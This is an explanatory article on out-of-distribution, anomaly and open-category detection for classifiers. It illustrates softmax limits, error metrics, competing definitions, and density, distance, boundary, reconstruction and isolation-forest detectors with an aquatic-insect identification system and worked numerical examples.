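# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs, anomalies and unknown categories

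## What is an unreliable input, and how does a detector flag one?

A classifier is a program trained on examples labelled by people to assign each input, such as a photograph, to one category on a fixed list. It picks a category for any input in the right format, even a picture of something that isn't on the list. Anomaly detection, open-category detection and out-of-distribution detection are closely related lines of research on noticing such inputs, so that someone can withhold or check the classifier's answer. A detector typically gives each input a score that rises as the input looks less like the training data, and flags the input when the score passes a limit.

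Biologists judge the health of a freshwater stream by netting a sample of its insect larvae, identifying each specimen and tallying the species. Netting takes minutes but identification can take days, so a group at Oregon State University built BugID, a system that photographs the larvae and classifies the pictures. Thomas Dietterich (2021), a member of the group, reports in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* that the classifier covered 54 classes of interest to the US Environmental Protection Agency, but about 1,200 species of freshwater insect live in the United States, and a net also brings up small stones, leaves and rubbish. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) points out that a classifier that makes no allowance for these other inputs will count specimens of other species as ones it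 was trained on, and the survey will reach wrong conclusions about the stream.

Dietterich reports that a simple estimate in 2011 put the equal error rate for distinguishing new classes from the 54 trained ones at about 20%. At the setting where the two error rates are equal, the system would reject about one in five specimens of the trained classes and accept about one in five specimens of new classes. He considered the classifier unusable until someone solved this problem, and in 2021 he still listed it as open.

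More training data would narrow the gap but not close it. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, estimates that about 76,000 freshwater insect species exist worldwide. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of moth photographs for testing detectors, reports that over 80% of all insect species have not been scientifically described. It adds that only 65% of the roughly two million species in the Catalogue of Life have any record in the main pooled database of sightings, and that many projects deliberately leave out species by training on a regional checklist. Even routine sampling in one year does not cover all the classes found the next. *AquaMonitor* (Impiö, Rehsen and colleagues, 2025) contains photographs of invertebrates from Finland's lake monitoring programme. Its training set has 128 classes from 2021. The programme visited a partly different set of lakes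 in 2022, and the test set from that year contains 85 of those classes and 24 that the training set lacks.

### Four reasons to distrust an answer

Dietterich distinguishes four situations in which a classifier's answer is unreliable. First, the input may lie close to the boundary between two known categories, so that its features are ambiguous. The stoneflies *Calineuria* and *Doroneuria*, for example, look much alike from above. *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples* (Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues, 2010) reports a test in which 26 students and faculty members, who had just studied 50 labelled pictures of the pair, identified only 78.6% of new pictures correctly. Second, the training labels may contain errors because experts confuse two species, and the classifier learns those errors. Two taxonomists identified each BugID specimen independently,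 which gives some protection against this. Third, the input may fall where training examples are scarce. In the Finnish collection, 63 classes have fewer than five specimens, and 22 of those have just one. Fourth, the input may belong to a category that is missing from the training data, in which case every available answer is wrong.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs helps where training data is scarce or lacks a category. It does little about ambiguity or bad labels, because both can occur where training data is plentiful. For example, a larva that could be either *Calineuria* or *Doroneuria* may resemble hundreds of training pictures. Detecting mistakes on familiar-looking inputs therefore requires a separate test.

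A detector can also flag only some of the inputs from missing categories. It relies on appearance, so it can miss a new species that looks much like a trained one and therefore falls among the training examples. Most new species encountered in the field are probably like this. Chen and colleagues gathered unseen moth species from the edges of each region they studied, and far more of these share a genus with a trained species than do the Australian moths used for comparison.

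### Why the class probabilities must add up to one

A classifier usually reports a probability with its answer, but because of how the program computes these probabilities, a leaf cannot get a low one for every category. BugID used hand-designed image descriptors and large sets of decision trees, and a current system would use a neural network, but both can only choose among the categories they were trained on. According to Bendale (2016), most recognition systems are designed on the assumption that all the categories are known in advance.

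In a network the calculation has three steps, which Dietterich sets out as follows.

1. The network turns the photograph *x* into a list of numbers *z*, the activations of the layer just before the class scores. These are the features. His example has 1,024 of them.
2. For each class *k* the network has a matching list of weights *w*ₖ. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products, which gives a raw class score, or logit: ℓₖ = *w*ₖ · *z*.
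3. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: *p*ₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

Taking the exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. The largest result is the softmax confidence.

The total in the last step runs over the trained classes only, with no term for "none of these", so the probabilities for 54 kinds of insect still add up to 100% when the photograph shows a leaf. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose a network with three classes computes logits of 9, 6 and 5 for one picture, and 2, −1 and −2 for another. The second picture scores 7 lower on every class, yet both get the same probabilities, about 94%, 5% and 2%, because a shift shared by every logit cancels in the division. The probabilities express how the classes compare with one another, on the assumption that one of them is right.

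Softmax confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar images, enough to make a crude detector, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will be. Liu and colleagues point out that classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low measure that confidence with respect to the known categories. It is easy to construct cases in which such a classifier is confident but wrong about an input from outside those categories.

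BugID had a separate check for this reason. Before classifying a picture, the system estimated the probability that it showed any of the trained kinds, and rejected it if the probability was too low. Lytle and colleagues found that this check needed different evidence than the classifier did, because telling stoneflies apart depends on the parts in which they differ, while rejecting a mayfly depends on the parts that stoneflies share.

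### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

Nominal data, also called in-distribution data, come from the process that produced the training set. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different process, and an alien is an input from a category absent from the training data. The detector computes an anomaly score *A*(*x*) for each input, with higher scores meaning less like the nominal data, and flags the input if *A*(*x*) exceeds a threshold τ. Liu and colleagues note that a threshold can rarely separate aliens from nominal inputs perfectly. Their scores overlap, so raising τ misses more aliens and lowering it flags more nominal inputs. Choosing τ is hard because people seldom have labelled examples of the aliens the detector will encounter.

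Ten invented inputs, five nominal and five OOD, are enough to show how researchers measure the errors.

| Input | Origin | Anomaly score | Result at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained stonefly, specimen 1 | nominal | 0.05 | accepted |
| Trained stonefly, specimen 2 | nominal | 0.10 | accepted |
| Trained stonefly, specimen 3 | nominal | 0.20 | accepted |
| Untrained stonefly | OOD | 0.30 | accepted (missed alarm) |
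| Trained stonefly, specimen 4 | nominal | 0.35 | accepted |
| Untrained mayfly | OOD | 0.60 | flagged |
| Untrained caddisfly | OOD | 0.65 | flagged |
| Trained stonefly, damaged | nominal | 0.70 | flagged (false alarm) |
| Leaf fragment | OOD | 0.80 | flagged |
| Small stone | OOD | 0.95 | flagged |

The false alarm rate is the share of nominal inputs that the detector flags. Here it flags one of five, the damaged specimen, so the rate is 20%. The missed alarm rate is the share of OOD inputs or aliens that it fails to flag, also one of five here. The two rates are equal, so 0.5 is an equal-error threshold, and this toy detector's error rate is close to the 2011 estimate for the insects. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch the untrained stonefly but would also flag specimen 4.

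Both rates change with the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing one, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. This area equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random nominal one. In the table, the OOD input scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

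FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of nominal inputs. With only five nominal inputs, the threshold has to accept all five. One odd-looking nominal specimen raises it to 0.70, and three of the five OOD inputs score below that, so FPR95 is 60% even though the detector's AUROC looked respectable.

Some papers use FPR95 in the reverse sense, because the false positive rate (FPR) depends on which group counts as positive. Dietterich treats OOD inputs as the positives, sets the threshold to catch 95% of them, and reports the share of nominal inputs flagged. He considers this the most relevant measure for safety. On the ten inputs, this puts the threshold just under 0.30 and gives two false alarms, a rate of 40%. From here on, FPR95 means the version that accepts 95% of nominal inputs, except where a study uses the other.

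"False alarm rate" is also ambiguous. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, studies the detection of blocked rain gauges and uses the phrase for the share of alarms that are false, a natural choice when each alarm may send a technician to a distant weather station. The two rates can differ widely, as they do in BugID's published results. Lytle and colleagues trained the system on nine kinds of stonefly and tested it with ten other invertebrates mixed in. Over three splits of the data, they measured equal error rates between 20.1% and 23.2% and an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88. The totals from their results table show that the system rejected 757 of 3,826 stonefly images, a false alarm rate of 20% in the sense used here. It accepted 240 of 1,047 test images of the other animals, a missed alarm rate of 23%. But 757 of its 1,564 alarms were for stoneflies, so 48% of its alarms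 were false. That figure depends on the mixture in the sample. If the other animals are rarer, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even though the detector is no worse.

The 240 inputs that the detector failed to flag were also spread unevenly over the nine categories. The system classified 68 of them as the genus *Zapada*, where they made up 13% of all its classifications, and only one as *Moselia*. A biologist reading the tally would have overestimated how much *Zapada* was in the stream.

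### What happens after a flag

At minimum, a system can abstain on a flagged input, which means giving no answer. Abstaining can bias a survey if the system rejects some kinds of insect more often than others. At the equal-error setting, BugID rejected 7.6% of the *Moselia* images and 25.5% of those of another stonefly, *Hesperoperla*, so a tally that dropped the rejects would misstate the proportions of the two.

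Lytle and colleagues therefore intended the rejects to go to a taxonomist, and expected automation to increase the demand for taxonomists because laboratories would process more samples. The threshold, which BugID let its users choose, determines how much work reaches the expert. A strict setting rejected 89.8% of the animals BugID had not been trained on, but also 38.9% of the stoneflies. That may suit a sample full of unknown species, but in an ordinary sample the expert would have to do a large part of the routine identification that the system was meant to take over.

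Flagged specimens can also become training data. Once an expert has named them, a new kind can be added to the list of known categories. Dietterich gave the same remedy in a 2024 talk, which is to collect examples of the new category and retrain. Experts may need more than a photograph to name a specimen. Chen and colleagues compared the DNA of moths from an island in Panama with a reference database, and treated a divergence of more than 1.5% from the closest match as a sign of a species new to science. More than 50 of the species they had photographed there are probably new to science.

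However, retraining is the wrong response when the flagged input is a leaf or a familiar insect under a new lamp. Tematelewo argues that current vision systems handle only one type of novelty, and proposes a baseline system for wildlife photographs from the Serengeti. The system first detects that something is unusual, then identifies the kind of change, and only then chooses a response. An unfamiliar animal needs a new label. If the lighting or camera angle has changed, the old label is still correct, and the system has to learn to recognise the same animal under the new conditions.

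## How do anomaly detection, open-category detection and out-of-distribution detection differ?

Anomaly detection, open-category detection and out-of-distribution detection differ in the training data they assume, the inputs the detector has to catch, and the output they require. Their methods overlap heavily, and some authors use the names interchangeably. For example, a larva of an unknown kind and a larva of a familiar kind under a new lamp can both get a high anomaly score, but the classifier has a correct label only for the familiar one. Whether the detector is right to flag the familiar larva depends on which of the three problems the researchers are trying to solve.

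### Training data, test data and output

In anomaly detection, the training examples usually have no category labels, and some of them may themselves be anomalies. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, write the source of such data as a mixture:

P = (1 − η) P⁺ + η P⁻

Here P⁺ is the distribution of nominal data, P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies, and η is the share of anomalies mixed in accidentally. This can happen when, for example, engineers recording a machine in normal use don't notice that a part has begun to wear. The detector outputs only a score or a flag, so in the stream survey it would pick out the unusual pictures without naming any species.

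Authors disagree about whether contaminated training data is part of the definition of anomaly detection. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) distinguish anomaly detection by its unfiltered training data. Dietterich also allows a version in which every training example is nominal.

In open-category detection, every training example has a label from a list of *K* categories. The test data include new examples of those categories as well as aliens, which belong to none of them. The system has to reject the aliens and name the category of everything else. Many researchers call this problem open set recognition.

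OOD detection usually starts from the same kind of labelled data as open-category detection and requires the same two outputs. In Dietterich's formulation, they differ only in which test inputs the system should reject. These inputs come from another data set in OOD detection, whereas in open-category detection they belong to new categories.

### Two meanings of "anomaly"

Ruff and colleagues trace formal definitions of "discordant observations" in statistics to the nineteenth century. In 1969 Grubbs defined an anomaly as an observation that deviates markedly from other members of the data set. *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) notes that this deviation can mean distance or density. Hawkins's popular definition, quoted in *Sequential Ensemble Learning for Outlier Detection* (2016), adds a cause: an outlier deviates so much that it arouses "suspicion that it was generated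 by a different mechanism".

Hawkins's definition joins a piece of evidence, the deviation, to a conclusion about where the point came from. Dietterich's definition keeps the origin, so that an anomaly is any data point from a process other than the one behind the nominal data. Ruff and colleagues, a group that includes Dietterich, keep the deviation. They define the set of anomalies as

𝒜 = {*x* : *p*⁺(*x*) ≤ *t*},

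where *p*⁺(*x*) is the density of nominal data at *x*, roughly how thickly nominal examples cluster there, and *t* is a small limit.

A rare nominal specimen is an anomaly if anomalies are defined by low density, but not if they are defined by origin. Suppose one larva in 5,000 belongs to an oddly shaped species that the training set covers. Its origin is nominal because the usual netting and photography produced it, but few training pictures lie near it, so its density is low and it falls in 𝒜. The same can happen without any rare species. About 95% of the values from a standard bell curve lie between −1.96 and 1.96, so a detector that flags everything outside that range will flag about 50 of every 1,000 nominal values. If the sample contains only nominal values, all of these alarms are false.

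Some authors use separate words for these cases. Ruff and colleagues give an example in which cats are the nominal data, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a new breed is a novelty. Ruff and colleagues then drop the distinction because essentially the same methods detect all three. The appropriate response still differs. People often delete outliers as noise, study anomalies for their own sake, and update the model to include novelties. Deleting the rare larva would make the survey undercount a species it was meant to count.

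A point from a different process can also fall where nominal data are dense. *Algorithmic Frameworks for the Detection of High Density Anomalies* (2020) is about such cases. Ruff and colleagues give the example of images in which a dog may resemble a cat with similar fur more closely, pixel by pixel, than some cat breeds resemble each other.

Detectors nevertheless rely on density because they have plenty of nominal examples and few or none of anything else. How well low density indicates a foreign origin depends on where the foreign inputs fall. Let α be the share of test inputs from another process, and let *p*ₐ(*x*) be the density of those inputs. The chance that a given input is foreign is then

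α *p*ₐ(*x*) / [α *p*ₐ(*x*) + (1 − α) *p*⁺(*x*)].

If foreign inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere, *p*ₐ is constant, and ranking inputs from lowest to highest *p*⁺ also ranks them from most to least likely to be foreign. Ruff and colleagues note that several well-known methods assume this implicitly. The assumption fails for unknown insects, because many of them look like species in the training data. If α is 0.1, an input is as likely to be foreign as nominal wherever *p*ₐ is nine times *p*⁺, even in a region full of training examples.

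### From one class to open space

In one-class classification, a program learns from examples of a single category and draws a boundary around them. According to *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013), advocates of using this approach for image search argued that the pictures a user wants tend to cluster, while unwanted pictures can show anything. Salehi and colleagues treat one-class classification as the extreme case of open set recognition, with only one known category (*K* = 1).

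Scheirer and colleagues gave what they describe as the first formal definition of open set recognition. They objected that ordinary classifiers apply each label to too wide a range of inputs. A support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time, separates two groups by placing a flat boundary as far from both as possible. If it learns to separate dogs from frogs and birds, it will label everything on the dogs' side of the boundary as a dog, however far it is from any dog in the training set. In their illustration, it labels a raccoon as a dog.

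They call the region far from the training examples open space. Open space risk is the fraction of the accepted region that consists of open space:

R_O(*f*) = ∫_O *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫_S *f*(*x*) d*x*

The function *f*(*x*) equals 1 where the classifier accepts an input as a member of the category and 0 elsewhere. O is open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes a later definition that makes "far" precise by drawing a small ball around each training example. Open space is then the part of S outside these small balls. For several known categories, *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) counts the open space that the classifier assigns to any of them.

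Open space risk can be large even in a simple case. Suppose a classifier uses two features, the training examples fill a circle of radius 1, and S is a circle of radius 10 with the same centre. With a straight boundary through the centre, the classifier accepts half of each circle. The accepted half of the small circle has 1% of the area of the accepted half of S, so the open space risk is 99%. With ten features, volume grows with the tenth power of the radius, so the risk is 99.9% even if S has only twice the radius of the ball that contains the training examples.

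A classifier could avoid this risk by accepting almost nothing. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open set recognition as minimising R_O(*f*) + λR_E(*f*), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets the weight of that error. Their method adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first and accepts only inputs that fall between the two. Bendale later proved that OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax step, bounds open space risk.

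However, open space risk measures volume, not how often unknown inputs occur in each region. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas are possible and that theirs omits how common each class is, which nobody knows for unknown classes. A stonefly from an unknown class that looks like one from a training class lies outside open space, so a classifier with zero open space risk can still mislabel it.

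### How "out-of-distribution" narrowed to new categories

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set out two tasks: predicting whether a classifier has made an error on a test example, and predicting whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. For the second task, they tested image classifiers on pictures from other data sets and text classifiers on documents about subjects held out of training. They also gave product reviews to a film-review classifier, and tweets to a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text. In these last two tests the inputs still have correct labels, because a product review can be favourable and a noun in a tweet is still a noun.

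Researchers now call these changes semantic shift and covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(*X*), that leaves the relation between inputs and labels, P(*Y*|*X*), unchanged. One of its examples is a dog wearing a raincoat. In semantic shift the relation changes, as when a classifier for dogs and cats receives a fox. Tamang and colleagues count both as OOD, but they want a model to classify the dog correctly and reject the fox.

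Most work on OOD detection now looks for semantic shift only, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). People generally expect a classifier to cope with changes in appearance, so a detector shouldn't reject an input just because its appearance has changed. Yang and colleagues make exceptions for uses that call for caution, such as medical imaging, where a model may have to reject anything unlike its training data, and for game-playing programs that were never meant to work in another environment.

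Yang and colleagues write semantic shift as P(*Y*) ≠ P′(*Y*), meaning that the distribution of labels has changed. This condition is looser than they intend, because it also holds when known categories merely become more or less common. Biologists running a stream survey want to measure those proportions, so a change in them is no reason to reject a larva. Yang and colleagues also state a stricter rule in words, which requires that OOD inputs share no labels with the training data.

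### The taxonomy of Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues use "generalized OOD detection" as an umbrella term for anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition, OOD detection and outlier detection. They sort the tasks by four questions:

- Is the change semantic or covariate?
- Do the nominal data contain one class or several?
- Must the system also classify the nominal inputs?
- Does the system train first and meet new inputs later, or does it receive all the data at once?

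| Task | Change to detect | Nominal classes | Classify nominal inputs? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | covariate | treated as one group | no | defects in a manufactured product |
| One-class novelty detection | semantic | one | no | one handwritten digit against the other nine |
| Multi-class novelty detection | semantic | several | no | six digits against the other four |
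| Open set recognition | semantic | several | yes | the same six digits, which the system must also tell apart |
| OOD detection | semantic | usually several | yes | photographs of animals and vehicles against house numbers |
| Outlier detection | either | whatever the majority is | no | a few stray digits in a collection of one digit |

Anomaly detection also has a semantic form, which Yang and colleagues consider the same problem as novelty detection. Outlier detection is the only task in the table where all the data is available at once. Yang and colleagues concede that it fits their framework poorly, and include it partly because the tasks' names confuse people.

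Open set recognition and OOD detection have the same entries in the three middle columns. Yang and colleagues say that they address the same problem but follow different conventions. Researchers in open set recognition discourage the use of extra training data because they want a guaranteed limit on open space risk. This rules out outlier exposure, which means training the classifier on examples from outside its known classes. Researchers in OOD detection allow outlier exposure and also study a wider range of tasks, such as assigning several labels to one image.

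### Two ways to run a test

Researchers in the two fields also build their tests differently. Dietterich illustrates this with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. For OOD detection, researchers train a classifier on MNIST and add images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format, to the test set. For open-category detection, they train on the digits 1 to 5 and test on all ten.

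Dietterich considers the clothing test easier than the test with held-out digits, because separate collections differ in their overall image statistics as well as their subjects. Held-out digits come from the same collection as the training digits and look much like them. The clothing test is also more convenient, because a researcher can download a trained network and evaluate it on another data set. But he argues that it rarely matches real use, since a machine that reads postcodes is unlikely to receive pictures of clothes. He makes an exception for changes in how people collect the images, such as new lighting or a new camera.

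The usual benchmarks leave out this realistic exception, a known species under a new lamp, because their nominal and OOD data must not share categories.

Yang and colleagues give a different reason for grouping the five fields together. They argue that the fields have developed in isolation, and that researchers should compare methods and learn from one another across them. Salehi and colleagues give the example of training on outside examples, which was called outlier exposure in one place and background modelling in another, and closely resembles a form of semi-supervised anomaly detection. Researchers in each field treated the idea as new. Yang and colleagues also describe a case where a classifier could plausibly receive unrelated pictures, in which users upload selfies to a food classifier.

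These arguments support sharing methods, but they don't make a result on clothing good evidence about stoneflies. BugID photographs even a leaf caught in the net with the same apparatus as the larvae, so a detector that succeeds on clothing by picking up differences between image collections would not have those differences to use.

Holding out digits is more realistic but still mild. Scheirer and colleagues measure how open a test is with the formula

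openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)],

where the target classes are those that the system must identify. The result is zero when the test contains no new classes. Training on five digits and testing on ten gives 18%. BugID's 54 classes, set against the roughly 1,200 freshwater species in the United States and with each class counted as one species, give 71%.

### Five inputs to the insect classifier

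The same picture can be classified differently under these definitions. In the table below, low density is how Ruff and colleagues' formula defines an anomaly. A different process is how Dietterich defines one, and it is also the broad sense of OOD that Hendrycks and Gimpel started with. A new category is what open-category detection and most current work on OOD detection aim to find.

| Input | Low density? | Different process? | New category? |
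|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trained species | yes | no | no |
| Species absent from training | only if it looks unusual | yes | yes |
| Leaf | very probably | yes | yes |
| Blurred picture of a trained species | yes, if blur is rare in training | only if something has changed, such as a damaged lens | no |
| Trained species, new camera | if the pictures look different enough | yes | no |

The answers for the leaf and the unknown species assume that someone removed such things from the training set. If researchers instead trained an anomaly detector on the unsorted contents of many nets, leaves might be common enough to count as nominal, and the detector would be more likely to flag a rare stonefly.

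The two definitions differ most on pictures from the new camera. Suppose a detector flags every picture the camera takes of a trained species. These flags are all correct detections if the aim is to notice a different process, but all false alarms if the aim is to find new categories. Under either definition, the count doesn't depend on whether the classifier names the species correctly.

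## How can a detector tell that an input is unusual without using a classifier?

A detector that uses no classifier needs only a list of numbers describing each input and a set of training examples that are mostly nominal. The numbers can be raw measurements or quantities chosen by hand, such as the length and colour of a larva. Dietterich groups the methods into four families, based on density, distance, a boundary or reconstruction.

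### Density

A density-based detector estimates P(*x*), the density of nominal data at the input *x*. Its anomaly score is the surprisal, *A*(*x*) = −log P(*x*), which rises as the density falls.

The simplest model is a Gaussian, or bell curve, in as many dimensions as there are variables. Fitting it takes two calculations: the mean μ of the training examples, and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. With *d* variables, the surprisal is

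*A*(*x*) = ½ *D*²(*x*) + ½ log[(2π)ᵈ det Σ], where *D*²(*x*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

*D* is the Mahalanobis distance from *x* to the mean, a distance measured relative to the spread of the data in each direction. The other term is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by surprisal gives the same order as ranking them by *D*.

In a two-variable example, Dietterich drew 100 points from a known Gaussian and fitted a mean of (1.969, 1.895), variances of 1.081 and 4.001, and a covariance of 1.462.

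1. At the mean, *D* is zero, so only the constant term remains. The determinant of Σ is 1.081 × 4.001 − 1.462² = 2.188, and the surprisal is log(2π√2.188) = 2.229.
2. The point (3, −2) differs from the mean by 1.031 on the first variable and −3.895 on the second. Putting these into the formula gives *D*² = (4.25 + 11.75 + 16.40) / 2.188 = 14.81, so *D* is 3.85.
3. Half of 14.81 is 7.406, and adding 2.229 gives a surprisal of 9.635.

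Neither coordinate of (3, −2) is very unusual by itself. The first is 0.99 standard deviations from its mean and the second is 1.95, so both lie within the central 95% of a bell curve. The point is unusual because the two variables normally rise together, and here one is high while the other is low. The 11.75 in the calculation comes from this mismatch. The point (3, 5.79) is just as far from the mean in a straight line, but both of its values are high, so the same term becomes −11.75. Its *D*² is only 4.07 and its surprisal 4.27. If the Gaussian fits, 5% of nominal inputs have a *D*² above 5.99. A threshold set there flags (3, −2) and accepts (3, 5.79).

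Real data often form several clusters, which a single Gaussian fits badly. A Gaussian mixture adds up several Gaussians, each with its own mean, covariance and weight. Kernel density estimation goes further and places a small bump, or kernel, on each of the *N* training examples:

P(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *k*(‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖, σ²)

The kernel *k* is often a Gaussian, and its width σ is the bandwidth. Dietterich considers the shape of the kernel fairly unimportant but the bandwidth very important. Suppose the training values of a single variable are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for one species, and 10, 12, 14 and 16 for a more variable one. No single bandwidth suits both species. With a bandwidth of 0.1, a new value of 13 looks extremely anomalous, because the nearest kernels are at e⁻⁵⁰ of their peak height there, even though 13 fits in well with the second group. A bandwidth of 1 solves this, but then the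 density is higher at 1.3 than at 13, even though 1.3 is ten times as far from the first group as neighbouring members of that group are from each other.

Neural networks can also estimate densities by learning to transform a Gaussian into the distribution of the data, though they have their own problems on images.

### Distance

A detector only has to rank inputs by how unusual they are, which doesn't require a probability density. The simplest distance-based score is the distance from the input to the closest training example. Using the *k* nearest examples makes the score less sensitive to a single stray example. Some versions average the *k* distances, and others use the distance to the *k*th neighbour.

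The local outlier factor (LOF) adjusts for how crowded the neighbourhood is. In simplified form,

LOF(*x*) ≈ *d*ₖ(*x*) / average of *d*ₖ(*n*) over the *k* nearest neighbours *n* of *x*,

where *d*ₖ is the distance from a point to its own *k*th nearest neighbour. A result near 1 means that the input is about as isolated as its neighbours are.

The two methods give different results on the insect values above. With *k* = 1, a new value of 18 is 2 away from its nearest neighbour, 16, while a new value of 1.3 is only 1 away from 0.3, so a nearest-neighbour detector scores 18 as more unusual. LOF scores 1.3 as more unusual. It gives 18 a score of 1, because 16 is also 2 away from its own nearest neighbour, and gives 1.3 a score of 10, because 0.3 is only 0.1 away from its own.

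Both methods depend on how distance is measured. If two variables are strongly correlated, such as the length and width of a larva, ordinary distance partly counts the same difference twice. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this, and researchers also apply it to the features inside a trained network.

### Boundary

Boundary methods perform one-class classification, enclosing most of the training data in a surface. The one-class support vector machine (OCSVM) starts with a kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′), which here measures the similarity of two inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel implicitly maps each input to a point Φ(*x*) in a new space, where the method looks for a flat boundary that separates most of the training examples from the origin:

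minimise ½‖*w*‖² + (1/ν*N*) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to *w* · Φ(*x*ᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here *w* sets the direction of the boundary and ρ its offset. The slack ξᵢ is positive for a training example on the wrong side, and ν limits the share of such examples. The solution is

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ αᵢ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) − ρ,

which is positive for inputs that the method accepts, so the anomaly score is −*f*(*x*). An input unlike every training example has a similarity near 0 to all of them. The sum is then close to 0, *f*(*x*) is close to −ρ, and the input falls on the origin's side of the boundary.

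Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses the mapped examples Φ(*x*ᵢ) in a ball. It chooses a centre *a* and radius *R* that minimise *R*² + *C* Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ‖Φ(*x*ᵢ) − *a*‖² ≤ *R*² + ξᵢ. A larger *C* penalises examples outside the ball more heavily.

Like kernel density estimation, the OCSVM formula adds up kernels centred on training examples, but it gives most examples a weight αᵢ of zero and compares the total with a cut-off. Both methods depend on a good bandwidth, which is hard to choose without labelled anomalies to test it on.

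### Reconstruction

A reconstruction method compresses an input into fewer numbers, tries to rebuild the input from them, and uses the error as the anomaly score. A method that has learned the regularities of normal data should produce a larger error on inputs that don't fit them.

Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with straight lines and flat planes. After subtracting the mean, it finds the *d* × ℓ matrix *W* that minimises Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *W W*ᵀ*x*ᵢ‖², where ℓ is smaller than *d*. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ reduces an input to ℓ numbers, and multiplying by *W* converts those back into *d* numbers. With two variables and ℓ = 1, PCA keeps an input's position along the direction in which the data vary most and discards its distance from that line. An autoencoder replaces the two multiplications with neural networks, an encoder *E* and a decoder *D*ₑ, which can fit curved patterns. Its score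 is *A*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *D*ₑ(*E*(*x*))‖.

Applying PCA to Dietterich's fitted Gaussian shows how its judgements differ from those of a density model.

| Point | Straight-line distance from mean | Mahalanobis distance | Surprisal | PCA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted mean | 0 | 0 | 2.23 | 0 |
| (3, 5.79) | 4.03 | 2.02 | 4.27 | 0.54 |
| (3, −2) | 4.03 | 3.85 | 9.64 | 2.44 |
| (5.80, 11.13) | 10.00 | 4.66 | 13.08 | 0 |

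PCA gives (3, −2) a large error because the point breaks the usual relation between the variables. The last point has the highest surprisal but no error, because it lies on the line that PCA kept and PCA can rebuild any point on that line perfectly, however far out it is.

Dietterich's earliest example of using reconstruction error to flag unusual inputs is NavLab, a self-driving van from 1992. Its network predicted a steering angle from the camera image and also tried to reproduce the image. A poor reproduction suggested that the steering angle was unreliable. A later example uses data from ChemCam, an instrument on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory that fires a laser at rocks and records 6,144 bands of the resulting spectrum. A program called DEMUD fits PCA only to spectra that a scientist has marked as uninteresting, then shows the scientist the spectrum with the largest reconstruction error.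 According to Dietterich, it finds interesting samples quickly.

### Isolation forest

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate one example from the rest. It builds each tree as follows.

1. Pick a variable at random.
2. Pick a threshold at random between the smallest and largest values of that variable, and split the examples there.
3. Repeat on each side until every example is alone.

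An example's depth is the number of splits needed to isolate it. Suppose all but one of a variable's values lie between 0 and 10, and the other is 100. A random threshold between 0 and 100 has a 90% chance of falling above 10, which would isolate the outlier in a single split. Isolating one of the other examples usually takes many more splits.

A single random tree is unreliable, so the method typically builds 100 and averages the depths. The score is

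*A*(*x*) = 2^(−*d̄*(*x*)/*r*),

where *d̄*(*x*) is the average depth and *r* is the depth expected for a tree of that size. For trees built on 256 examples, *r* is about 10.2. An input with an average depth of 10.2 scores 0.5, one with a depth of 4 scores 0.76, and one with a depth of 14 scores 0.39. Dietterich places the method in the distance family because the depth approximates the sum of the differences between the input and the training data on each variable.

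### Why extra variables hurt

Someone designing a detector may be tempted to include every variable that could conceivably help. This makes the detector's job harder in two ways.

The first problem is the geometry of high-dimensional space. The volume of a ball grows with the *d*th power of its radius, so the outer tenth of the radius contains 1 − 0.9ᵈ of the volume, which is 19% in two dimensions (where volume is area) and 99.997% in 100. If nominal examples fill such a ball evenly, nearly all of them lie near its edge, where we would expect anomalies. Distances between points also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. For independent Gaussian variables with equal spread, the standard deviation of the distance between two random points is about 52% of the average distance in two dimensions, but only 7% in 100.

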